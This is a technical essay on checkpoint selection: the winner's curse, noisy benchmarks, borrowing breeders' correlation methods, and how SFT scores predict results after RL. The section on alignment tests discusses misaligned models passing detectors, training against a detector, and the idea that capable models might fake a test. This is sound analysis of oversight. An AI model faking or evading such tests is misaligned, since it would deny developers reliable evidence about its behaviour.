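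Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores are equally repeatable, but it can change the ranking when the developer has tested some candidates more thoroughly than others. A candidate that scores 6 points above average on a test with a repeatability of 0.5 has an expected true lead of 3 points. Another that scores 5 points above average with a repeatability of 0.8 has an expected true lead of 4 points, so it is the better choice.

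### What happens on new questions

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the winner's curse directly in 75 SFT runs, mostly on maths, with a total of 1,038 checkpoints. Within a typical run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, a gap that seems large enough for selection to help a lot. They split the test questions randomly into halves 200 times. For each split, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves.

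The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95 percent interval −0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain came from luck with the selection questions.

Using more validation questions improved the choice of checkpoint. In 60 of the maths runs, Chang and colleagues selected checkpoints on separate validation questions and then measured accuracy on the test. With 32 validation questions, the chosen checkpoint averaged 0.31 points below the last one, though the interval just includes zero. With about 310, it was level with the last one, at 0.01 points above. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.70 points below the last one. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, even 1,024 validation questions gave a gain of only 0.09 points over the last checkpoint, again too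 small to distinguish from zero.

Selection might gain more among candidates trained on different data, since these came from the same run and the last checkpoint was a strong default. But the experiment shows that a spread of 3.5 points can be worth little, and that choosing by a small test can be worse than following a simple rule.

A developer can avoid this overstatement by selecting a checkpoint on one set of items and reporting its results on another. Rerunning the original test with freshly sampled answers isn't enough, because the winner keeps any advantage it had from the choice of items. But holding items back makes the selection test smaller and therefore noisier. If items are scarce, a developer can split them in half, select a checkpoint on each half, measure each winner on the other half, and average the two results. This estimates how well the selection procedure works, though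 the two winners may be different checkpoints.

Commercial developers face the same problem. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a 19-case test, built around known failures, that the team used to choose among reinforcement learning checkpoints. The number of passes fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. The two released checkpoints passed 19 and 18 cases, the highest counts in their runs, and the team warns that these scores "are not independent evidence of overall quality". The team gives a similar warning about its user trials, because it chose the released models from 24 candidates partly by the same trial results it reported.

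Perfect scores are easy to find on a test this short. A checkpoint with an 85 percent chance of passing each case has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 19. Among 20 such checkpoints with independent results, the chance that at least one passes all 19 is about 61 percent.

### Choosing with an alignment test

When developers use an alignment test to choose a checkpoint, the test result for that checkpoint overstates how well the model behaves. If they release only checkpoints that pass, every released model will have passed the test, including the ones that misbehave.

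Suppose 30 percent of candidates will misbehave after release. The test catches 80 percent of these and wrongly fails 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 will misbehave, and 60 of them pass. Of the 700 that will behave well, 630 pass. The test is very useful, since it lowers the risk from 30 percent to about 9 percent (60 of the 690 that pass), but some released models will probably still misbehave even if every one of them passed.

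A second test with the same error rates would cut the risk to about 2 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. But the 60 bad candidates that passed are the ones the first test missed, so a second test that misses the same kinds of misbehaviour will probably miss many of them too and add little.

These figures describe selection alone. A developer could also train against the test by penalising the model whenever it fails. MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this is far worse. In MacDermott's example, 90 percent of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If a developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. The example also assumes that every misaligned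 model that fails has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Training with a penalty would probably just move the model to those weights, leaving the chance of alignment at the original 10 percent.

The 50 percent follows from the assumptions, but the 10 percent is a guess about how training behaves, as MacDermott acknowledges, and the post reports no experiment. MacDermott also acknowledges that real developers don't try ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they aim for the highest score, not just a pass. A developer who keeps changing the training data until the model passes is doing something between selection and training, so the simple Bayes calculation will be too optimistic.

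Selection helps little when aligned models are rare. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as other models, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this objection. Selection also takes a lot of compute when each candidate is a full training run. In the example with the 90 percent failure rate, only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer would need five or six runs on average to get one that passes.

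A comment on MacDermott's post points out that candidates also tend to share their faults. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, concludes that every failed candidate should lower the developer's confidence in the next one. Suppose that the 30 percent in the earlier case is an average of two equally likely rates, with the training method producing misbehaving models either 10 percent or 50 percent of the time. If three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the failures make the 50 percent rate more likely, and the fourth has a 17 percent chance of misbehaving instead of 9 percent.

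The reply's main objection is that training against a test can make more of the models good while making the test less informative. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before testing multiplied by the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate. If 30 percent of models misbehave, the odds before testing are 7 to 3. Good models are 4.5 times as likely to pass, so the odds after passing are 10.5 to 1. If training made the test worthless, it would have to reduce misbehaviour from 30 percent to below 9 percent to beat selection. If good models remained twice as likely to pass, reducing it to below 16 percent would be enough. Whether training achieves this depends on the test and the model, and the reply contains no measurements either.

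The reply also argues that models may fake a test more easily late in training, when they are more capable and their values may be harder to change. This favours testing intermediate checkpoints while they are still too weak to fake the test, although a checkpoint that passes without faking can still change in later stages.

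## Estimating how an early score relates to final behaviour

The formula for the gain from selection contains ρ, the correlation between candidates' true early values and their true final values. Nobody can measure ρ directly, because every score contains noise. Breeders have the same problem estimating the genetic correlation between two traits, and their methods need only small changes to work on checkpoints.

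### Separating lasting differences from noise

An observed correlation has a genetic part and an environmental part. Walsh gives the formula:

observed correlation = *h*₁*h*₂ρ + *r*ₑ√((1 − *h*₁²)(1 − *h*₂²))

Here *h*₁² and *h*₂² are the heritabilities of the two traits, ρ is the genetic correlation, and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the parts of the two traits that animals don't inherit. The observed correlation mostly reflects genes when both heritabilities are high, and the environment when both are low.

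To isolate the genetic part of the correlation between two traits, breeders compare relatives, who share genes but not the same chance conditions. If cows with a high milk yield tend to have daughters with low-fat milk, a good summer for the mother cannot be the reason. Breeders divide the covariance between one trait in the mother and the other trait in the daughter by the square root of the product of the two same-trait mother-daughter covariances. In Walsh's dairy example, the same-trait covariances are 7.8 for yield and 0.035 for fat percentage, and the covariance across the two traits is about −0.19. The genetic correlation is therefore −0.19 ÷ √(7.8 × 0.035) = −0.36, while the observed correlation is −0.20.

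Breeders with large families can estimate the genetic correlation between two traits from the differences between families. They estimate how much families vary on each trait beyond what noise would produce, and how much the two traits vary together between families. The genetic correlation is the between-family covariance divided by the square root of the product of the between-family variances. The same method works for clones planted in several plots, since all copies have the same genes but each is exposed to different chance effects. Similarly, a developer can copy a checkpoint and put each copy through the remaining training with a different seed.

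### One test at two stages is two traits

Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, treated a single trait measured in two environments as two traits, so that the genetic correlation between them describes how well results in one environment carry over to the other. This correlation can be low. Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, calculated a genetic correlation of only 0.25 to 0.29 between the growth of mice on a normal diet and on a low-protein diet.

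A checkpoint's score on a refusal test after SFT and its score on the same test after reinforcement learning are two traits in this sense. Even if the prompts and grader are identical, a checkpoint could score well after SFT because of a habit that reinforcement learning removes, such as opening every doubtful reply with an apology. The developer therefore has to estimate the correlation between the two scores rather than assume it is 1.

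Some pairs can change rank order even when the correlation is near 1. Falconer compared the heights of ten inbred lines of a tobacco plant in two very different growing conditions. The genetic correlation was 0.93, and 7 of the 45 possible pairs of lines changed order. For normally distributed values with correlation ρ, the expected share of pairs that change order is arccos(ρ) ÷ π, which is 12 percent at 0.93, 30 percent at 0.6, and 50 percent at zero.

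The correlation can also depend on when the breeder measures. *An 8-Year Breeding Program for Asian Seabass Lates calcarifer* reports the genetic correlation between a fish's weight in a tank and in a cage as 0.91 at 180 days, 0.94 at 270 days and 0.59 at 360 days. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.33, so the apparent drop may not be real.

### A trial with checkpoints

The breeders' design translates into four steps.

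1. Take several candidates, including some that would not normally go forward.
2. Score each one on two separate sets of test items.
3. Train at least two copies of each through all the remaining stages, with different seeds.
4. Score the finished copies on new items, using one set for every candidate's first copy and another set for every second copy.

All candidates answer the same items within a set, but the sets differ so that a candidate whose strengths happen to suit one set doesn't get the same advantage twice. A developer choosing between recipes also needs several seeds at the early stage.

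The following refusal rates, in percent, are invented.

| Candidate | Early, set 1 | Early, set 2 | Final, first copy | Final, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 88 | 86 |
| B | 78 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| C | 76 | 82 | 80 | 82 |
| D | 76 | 70 | 88 | 86 |
| E | 78 | 76 | 76 | 82 |
| F | 78 | 80 | 84 | 78 |
| G | 72 | 74 | 84 | 78 |
| H | 76 | 74 | 80 | 86 |

The two early columns have a covariance of 16. The noise in one column is unrelated to the noise in the other, so their covariance estimates the variance of the true early values. The two final columns also have a covariance of 16, which estimates the variance of the true final values. Each early column has a covariance of 8 with each final column. The estimated correlation between the true early and final values is therefore 8 ÷ √(16 × 16) = 0.5.

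Noise weakens the correlation between any early column and any final column from a true value of 0.5 to an observed 0.29, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*. Each column has a variance of 27.4, of which 16 is real, so its repeatability is 0.58. When the noise at the two stages is unrelated, the second term of Walsh's formula is zero and the observed correlation is *h*₁*h*₂ρ, which here is 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29.

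A developer deciding how far to trust the early score should correct for noise in the final scores, which only obscures the relationship, but not for noise in the early score, which will distort the choice itself. The relevant measure is the accuracy, *h*ρ, which is 0.43 if the developer selects on the average of the two early sets. True final values have a standard deviation of 4 points, so picking the candidate with the highest early average out of eight would gain about 1.42 × 0.43 × 4, or 2.4 points of final refusal, on average. Individual candidates can do very differently. For example, D ties for the lowest early average but finishes level with A, which had the highest.

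Real trials are rarely this tidy, since runs crash and some candidates get more seeds than others. For uneven data like this, breeders use a *mixed model*, which treats each score as the sum of an overall average, a lasting effect of the plant or animal, and noise. *Genomic predictions of genetic variances and correlations among traits for breeding crosses* fits one to soybean lines grown in several environments, with a further term for each environment. *Statistical Power to Detect Genetic (Co)Variance of Complex Traits Using SNP Data* sets out the two-trait version, in which the lasting effects on the two traits have their own variances and a covariance, and these give the correlation. Software usually estimates them by *restricted maximum likelihood*, which finds the values that make the data most probable after allowing for the fact that the averages were estimated from the same data.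 Ignoring this would make the variance estimates too small.

For balanced data, the simpler calculation does about as well. In *Standard error of the genetic correlation*, Bijma and Bastiaansen (2014) ran both kinds of analysis on simulated breeding data and found very similar results.

### How many candidates it takes

Eight candidates are far too few. Robertson worked out the sampling error of a genetic correlation in 1959, for traits with equal heritabilities and equal numbers of offspring. Bijma and Bastiaansen give a more general formula for traits recorded on different relatives:

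standard error = √{[1/(*R*₁*R*₂) + (1 + 0.5/*R*₁² + 0.5/*R*₂² − 2/*R*₁ − 2/*R*₂)ρ² + ρ⁴] ÷ (*N* − 1)}

*N* is the number of families, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the family averages on the two traits. In 320 simulated breeding schemes, the formula was off by 3.2 percent on average. Bijma and Bastiaansen expect it to hold for repeated measurements too, though they did not check this. For checkpoints, *N* would be the number of candidates and *R* the repeatability of each candidate's average score.

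In the invented trial, both averages have a repeatability of 0.74, and the standard error is 0.42. An estimate of 0.5 with an error that large is of little use. The next table gives the approximate number of candidates needed when the true correlation is 0.5.

| Repeatability of the averages at both stages | For a standard error of 0.2 | For a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 57 |
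| 0.8 | 26 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 332 |

Breeders usually need more than 100 families to estimate the correlation between a trait and their target precisely enough. Bijma and Bastiaansen want a standard error of about 0.05, because selecting on a trait with a correlation of 0.9 to the target loses about 10 percent of the possible gain, while a correlation of 0.7 loses about 30 percent. A developer who only wants to know whether an early score is useful at all can accept a larger error.

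When compute is limited, testing more candidates is better than running more seeds per candidate. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 24 runs of the remaining stages, with scores as noisy as those in the invented trial. Running twelve candidates twice each gives a standard error of 0.34, running eight three times each gives 0.40, and running six four times each gives 0.46. Running each candidate once would allow even more candidates, but the developer could not then estimate the noise in the final scores from those runs. A compromise is to run most candidates once and repeat only some of them, using the mixed model to handle the uneven numbers of runs.

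Some textbooks give a shorter formula in which the standard error is proportional to 1 − ρ². It implies that an estimate has no error when the true correlation is 1, which is badly wrong for noisy scores. With 20 candidates and a repeatability of 0.5 at both stages, the standard error at a true correlation of 1 is still 0.32.

Such a trial would take too long for the largest models. Reinforcement learning for the larger Olmo 3 Think model took about five days, so training two copies of each of 26 candidates would take about 260 days on the same cluster. A developer would have to use smaller models, but by Falconer's reasoning small and large models are also two environments, so a correlation measured in small models may not hold in large ones.

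### Using the observed correlation instead

Genetic correlations take so much data to estimate that Cheverud proposed in 1988 that biologists could use observed correlations instead. He argued that environmental effects often act through the same pathways as genetic ones. For example, a gene or a good diet that makes an animal's legs longer probably makes its arms longer too.

Human data support the proposal. In *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations*, Sodini, Kemper and colleagues compared the two for 17 traits in 108,035 people. The correlations differed by 0.06 on average and by 0.24 at most.

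Other results that Sodini and colleagues review are less encouraging. Roff found that observed and genetic correlations agreed more closely for body measurements than for behaviour or life-history traits. Dochtermann compared published correlations between animal behaviours and found that the observed and genetic values differed by 0.27 on average, though they usually had the same sign. Hadfield and colleagues objected that the environment sometimes pushes two traits in the opposite direction from the genes. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* likewise argues that environmental effects can mask a genetic trade-off.

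The two correlations can also have the same sign but different sizes. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* reports a genetic correlation of −0.75 between aggression and docility in young blue tits, while the observed correlation was −0.46. Residual effects accounted for more than half the variance in each trait, and the correlation between the residual effects on the two traits was only −0.38.

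Cheverud's argument doesn't transfer to checkpoints, because luck in an early test and luck in a later training run don't act through a shared pathway. If the noise in the two measurements is unrelated, the observed correlation has the right sign but is too close to zero. A developer who relies on it will trust the early score too little, which is a fairly safe mistake.

Reusing test items can make the observed correlation higher than the underlying one. Suppose that the underlying correlation is 0.2 and both scores have a repeatability of 0.6, but the developer uses the same prompts at both stages, so the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.32. Correcting for attenuation increases the error, giving 0.32 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.53. A grader with the same quirks at both stages could have a similar effect, even with separate items.

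### Following only the promoted candidates

Most developers already have some data from past projects on how early scores relate to final ones, but only for the candidates they promoted. Because the early scores of those candidates differ so little, the correlation is weaker among them than across all candidates, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

For example, a correlation of 0.6 across all candidates falls to about 0.33 within the top fifth by early score. A developer who looked only at promoted models might conclude that the early score was nearly useless, even though it had been most useful in choosing which models to promote.

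The correction needs only the spread of early scores, which the developer has for every candidate:

corrected correlation = *r* ÷ √(*r*² + *u*²(1 − *r*²))

Here *r* is the correlation among promoted candidates, and *u* is the standard deviation of their early scores divided by that of all candidates. When the top fifth of candidates are promoted, *u* is 0.47, and the formula corrects an *r* of 0.33 to 0.6. Noise still attenuates the corrected value, which needs a separate correction.

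The formula assumes that final scores rise linearly with early scores and that the scatter around the line is the same at every early score, including those of rejected candidates, whose final scores are unknown. It also assumes that the developer promoted candidates on the early score alone. The Olmo team took one DPO candidate into reinforcement learning partly because of informal "vibe tests". If such impressions help predict final behaviour beyond what the early score predicts, the formula gives the wrong answer.

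The correction also does not make up for a small sample. With ten promoted candidates and an observed correlation of 0.33, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.38 to 0.80 before correction and from −0.66 to 0.94 after it.

It is better to deliberately carry some low-scoring candidates through to the end. Sampling candidates from both extremes gives the most precise estimate of a straight line's slope, but a few from the middle are needed to check that the relationship is linear. Sampling the extremes exaggerates the correlation, but the same formula corrects this, with *u* greater than 1.

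The uncorrected correlation of about 0.33 is the right estimate only when a developer has already narrowed the checkpoints to the top fifth and wants to choose among them by the same score.

### Mixing model families

A developer with too few candidates might pool models from several families, such as Olmo and Apertus. The correlation across the pool then depends on differences between families as well as within them.

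Suppose two families have the same number of checkpoints, and within each family, early and final scores are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. If one family averages 3 points higher on both scores, perhaps because its developers had better data, the pooled correlation is 0.69. That correlation would help someone choose between the families, but not between checkpoints within either one.

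Pooling can also hide a relationship. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 within each family, but one family averages 2 points higher on the early score and 2 points lower on the final score. The pooled correlation is then −0.2, and a developer who relied on it would pick the worse candidates in both families.

Geneticists routinely check for this. *Genetic covariance between indices of body condition and immunocompetence* used nestlings from two sites, so the researchers tested whether a difference between the sites could have produced their result. They decided it could not, partly because birds from both sites covered almost the full range on both traits. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* adjusts human data for ancestry, laboratory batch and which of 378 local areas a person was born in. A developer can subtract each family's average from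 its scores before calculating the correlation, or add a term for the family to the mixed model. With either method, a family with only one candidate contributes nothing to the estimate.

### Twenty benchmarks and nine data mixtures

Fan and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy before and after SFT averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones, but it varied very widely across their 20 benchmarks.

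| Benchmark | Test items | Correlation, 240 million weights | Correlation, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9,815 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1,267 | −0.31 | 0.32 |
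| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 638 | −0.07 | −0.43 |

Correlations estimated from only nine mixtures are very imprecise. For a correlation of 0.59, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval for a single benchmark excludes zero only if the correlation is at least about 0.67, and nine of the twenty benchmarks reach that at each size. None of the negative correlations is distinguishable from zero, so there is no good evidence that choosing a mixture by its WiC score either harms or helps.

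The averages over 20 benchmarks are more precise than any one correlation, but less precise than averages of 20 independent correlations would be, because all 20 come from the same nine mixtures. The difference between 0.49 and 0.59 is too small to establish that early scores predict better in larger models. The evidence for the ranking of benchmarks is stronger. The 20 correlations at one model size correlate at about 0.6 with the 20 at the other, so at least some of the differences between benchmarks are probably real, and HellaSwag looks like a good predictor.

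Noise weakens some of these observed correlations more than others. One benchmark has only 56 items, so a model's score on it has a standard error of about 6 points, yet its correlations are 0.73 and 0.68. MNLI has nearly 10,000 items, but its correlation was far weaker in the smaller models. A shortage of items can't explain that, but the mixtures may have differed very little on MNLI.

Fan and colleagues made nine mixtures by combining three sources of web text with three proportions of web text, code and reference material. The three mixtures built on one of the web sources also used a different code collection from the other six. A high correlation across all nine could therefore come mostly from differences between the sources, and be of little help in choosing proportions once the source is chosen. Three mixtures per source are too few to determine whether the correlation also holds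 within a source.

The effect of the training data depended on model size, in the way Falconer described. Compared with a lightly filtered source, web text filtered for educational content raised accuracy on sentence-inference tasks such as MNLI by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues also measured *confidence*, the average probability that a model gives to the answer it selects. The correlation between stages for confidence averaged 0.66 in the smaller models and 0.41 in the larger ones, while the correlation for accuracy showed the opposite trend.

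None of the 20 benchmarks measures refusal, sycophancy or honesty, and the models went through only one later stage, with one fine-tuning dataset. Fan and colleagues warn that pipelines with preference training or reinforcement learning may behave differently. They also warn that the patterns may not hold for abilities the fine-tuning data directly targets, and refusal is usually one of these abilities.

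## From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues stopped their models after SFT. In many pipelines reinforcement learning comes next, and the SFT score becomes the early score. Developers usually continue with the checkpoint that has the highest *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Several teams have tested this rule by training many SFT checkpoints with reinforcement learning. The best SFT checkpoint stayed best in some experiments and ended last in others.

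### Repeated and short examples

In the largest of these experiments, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of versions of three open models, Llama 3 (8 billion weights), Mistral NeMo (12 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). The work took more than a million GPU-hours. They used SFT on maths problems with solutions by stronger reasoning models, then GRPO on other maths problems, with each GRPO run taking up to five days. The final score was pass@1 averaged over seven maths benchmarks, with 64 answers per question.

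For one set of candidates, the researchers varied the number of examples and the number of *epochs*, or passes through the data. Mistral's score after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, training Llama without repeating examples lowered its score after SFT by 5 points but raised its score after reinforcement learning by 5.9 points. For the same SFT compute, however, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

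For the other set, the researchers kept the training procedure fixed and varied the training examples. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved fastest during SFT, probably because these solutions resemble what the models already write. But these models ended lower than those trained on a random sample. Olmo 3's terser models showed the opposite pattern under a similar cap on answer length, so the cap alone doesn't determine whether brevity helps.

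SFT raised Qwen3's score substantially, but after reinforcement learning most of the fine-tuned versions scored below the Qwen3 model that had skipped SFT. The exceptions had trained on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of their correlations because most of its versions ended with similar scores. Including it would probably have made the SFT score look less useful.

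### Predicting from pass@64 and held-out loss

The researchers tested two alternatives to pass@1. The first is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If a model gets *c* of *n* answers to a problem right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A problem that a model solves in 8 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 3 percent and a pass@64 of about 90 percent. GRPO can only learn to solve a problem if some sampled answers are correct, so pass@64 roughly measures how many problems it can work with.

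The second is *held-out loss*, which measures how poorly the model predicts solutions it did not train on. When training repeats the same examples many times, this loss rises even while benchmark scores improve, a sign that the model is memorising the examples.

The table gives the rank correlation between the final score that each measure predicts and the actual one.

| Candidates | Models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
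|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts of data and epochs | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts of data and epochs | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, different choices of examples | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different choices of examples | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because each choice of examples had its own held-out set, and losses on different sets are not comparable.

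Pass@1 did quite well here, with higher correlations than Fan and colleagues found between pretraining and SFT. If we treat rank correlations as ordinary ones, choosing the best of 16 Llama models by pass@1 raises the final score by about 1.3 standard deviations, and choosing by pass@64 raises it by about 1.7.

With so few models, the correlations are imprecise. For the ten Mistral models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95 for pass@1 and from about 0.7 to 0.98 for pass@64. Pass@64 came out ahead in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than any single row. But both pass@1 and pass@64 use the same benchmarks as the final score, and shared questions can inflate a correlation. Held-out loss doesn't have this advantage, so its correlations of 0.90 and 0.94 are more impressive than they look. (Whether to combine the two measures is a question for the section on indexes.)

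### The effect of reporting the best run

Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT recipe, scored at least four checkpoints per run, and reported the best score. The winner's curse therefore raises the reported score, probably by 1.03 standard deviations of noise (for the best of four runs) to 1.77 (for the best of sixteen independent scores). A developer who can afford only one run should expect a lower final score than the published one.

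If every recipe had the same noise and the same number of runs, taking the best score would raise all the final scores about equally and hardly affect the ranking. But "at least four" allows more runs for some recipes than others, and the best of eight runs is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the best score also favours recipes with more variable results. If models with a high pass@64 also have more variable runs, some of the correlation comes from the reporting rule. The rule also hides runs that peak early and then collapse.

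### How GRPO loses its signal

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) centers on a collapse of this kind. Its explanation starts from how GRPO grades answers.

1. The model writes *g* answers to a prompt. Each is correct with probability *p* and earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not.
2. Let *m* be the average reward in the group. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, its reward minus *m*, then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
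3. The average squared advantage in the group is *m*(1 − *m*), or *m* − *m*².
4. The expected value of *m* is *p*, and the expected value of *m*² is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*g*. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance of the advantages.

Expected variance = *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*g* + *p*^*g*. For groups of eight, the probability is one half at *p* = 0.083, so below that success rate most groups carry no signal. At *p* = 0.02, 85 percent carry none. (Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation. This strengthens weak signals, but it can't create one where all the rewards are equal.)

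The same thing happens above *p* = 0.917, where most groups are entirely correct. This is one reason to remove easy problems before reinforcement learning, as the Olmo team did.

The threshold applies to a single problem, whereas pass@1 is an average over many. If a model solves each problem 20 percent of the time, only 17 percent of groups of eight answers carry no signal. If it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is also 0.2, but no group carries a signal. SFT can therefore raise pass@1 while making answers to the same problem so alike that fewer groups carry a signal for reinforcement learning.

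### Two series of coding checkpoints

To test this, Aphale and Liu trained two open coding models on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs. They ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with a group size of eight, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. They also measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder were as follows.

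| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL, larger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

By peak pass@10, the checkpoint with the best SFT score ranked last and the one with the worst ranked first, with a gap of 0.325. These peaks come from 20 answers to each of 40 problems. In the larger evaluation, which used 128 answers per problem, the gap between these two checkpoints was only 0.044, and the checkpoint with 1.9 epochs ranked first. The larger evaluation used later scores instead of peaks, but this can't fully explain the smaller gap, because the 5.8-epoch model scored higher there than at its peak in the smaller evaluation. Both evaluations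 suggest that 5.8 epochs were too many, but the size of the harm differs greatly between them. In the larger evaluation, reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints, so none of them was a good start for this particular training run.

The other model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion weights, had a pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413 before reinforcement learning, far above the threshold. All four of its checkpoints improved, reaching a pass@10 between 0.841 and 0.884, and their ranking on pass@10 stayed the same. Four checkpoints would keep the same ranking by chance one time in 24. Two checkpoints tied for the highest initial pass@1, and they ended 0.009 and 0.014 below the best.

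The formula explains part of what happened to Qwen. In one seed, the pass@1 of the 5.8-epoch model fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200, where most groups would carry no signal. That explains why the model had trouble recovering, but not the initial fall. At the start, this checkpoint was well above the threshold, and the formula gives it a larger expected variance than the one-epoch checkpoint (0.133 against 0.112), so a developer who used the formula to choose between them would have picked the wrong one.

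Aphale and Liu attribute the initial fall to low entropy. Across the 15 Qwen models, entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of 0.69 with peak pass@10, while pass@1 had a correlation of −0.75. Both measures changed with the number of epochs, so we can't tell from these correlations whether low entropy caused the failure or just accompanied it.

To try to restore the entropy, the researchers also repeated the 5.8-epoch SFT with *label smoothing*, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 0.600, but peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 0.214, the lowest in the study. Higher entropy and a high initial pass@1 are therefore not enough to prevent collapse, though this result comes from a single seed. The extra probability may have gone to useless tokens.

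Pass@64 was a weaker predictor here than in the maths experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.57. It varied only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the five Qwen checkpoints. Kang and colleagues compared models trained on very different amounts and kinds of data, so there were larger differences for pass@64 to detect.

### Reweighting the SFT examples

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. Another model usually writes the SFT examples, and some of their steps lead into reasoning that the trained model would rarely produce on its own. During reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own answers, so it seldom reaches the situations those steps prepared it for.

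Their remedy, PEAR, changes how much each token of an example counts in SFT. The weight of a token depends on how likely the model is to continue as the example does:

weight of token *t* = γ^(*T* − *t*) × product, over all later tokens, of (probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the model that wrote the example)

*T* is the length of the example, and γ is 0.999, which slightly reduces the weight of early tokens. Suppose two tokens remain. The model that wrote them gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios are 1/3 and 1/2, so the current token gets a weight of about 1/6. The product of thousands of such ratios would vary enormously, so the researchers limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, and limit the final weight too.

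After identical GRPO, average maths accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher with PEAR than with ordinary SFT in three models. In a fourth, it was 39 percent with PEAR and 14 percent with ordinary SFT, though the ordinary version had done unusually badly. On logic puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 38.3 percent with PEAR and 13.1 percent with ordinary SFT, even though reinforcement learning used different puzzles from SFT. On an instruction-following test, PEAR raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's final score from 37.3 to 57.7 percent. Weighting each token only by its own ratio, ignoring the tokens after it, gave worse maths results than ordinary SFT in three of four models.

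The PEAR experiments are relevant to checkpoint selection, although PEAR itself is a training method. Zhang and colleagues trained 12 versions of the 1.7-billion-weight model with different SFT methods and tested each before and after reinforcement learning. One version, trained only on tokens that the model already found likely, fell from 20.0 to 10.0 percent on logic puzzles. Another, trained with a mild penalty for moving away from the base model, rose from 10.0 to 42.75 percent. Of the two PEAR versions, the one with the higher SFT score fell from 32.5 to 22.5 percent, ending below ordinary SFT, while the other rose from 20.0 to 45.0 percent.

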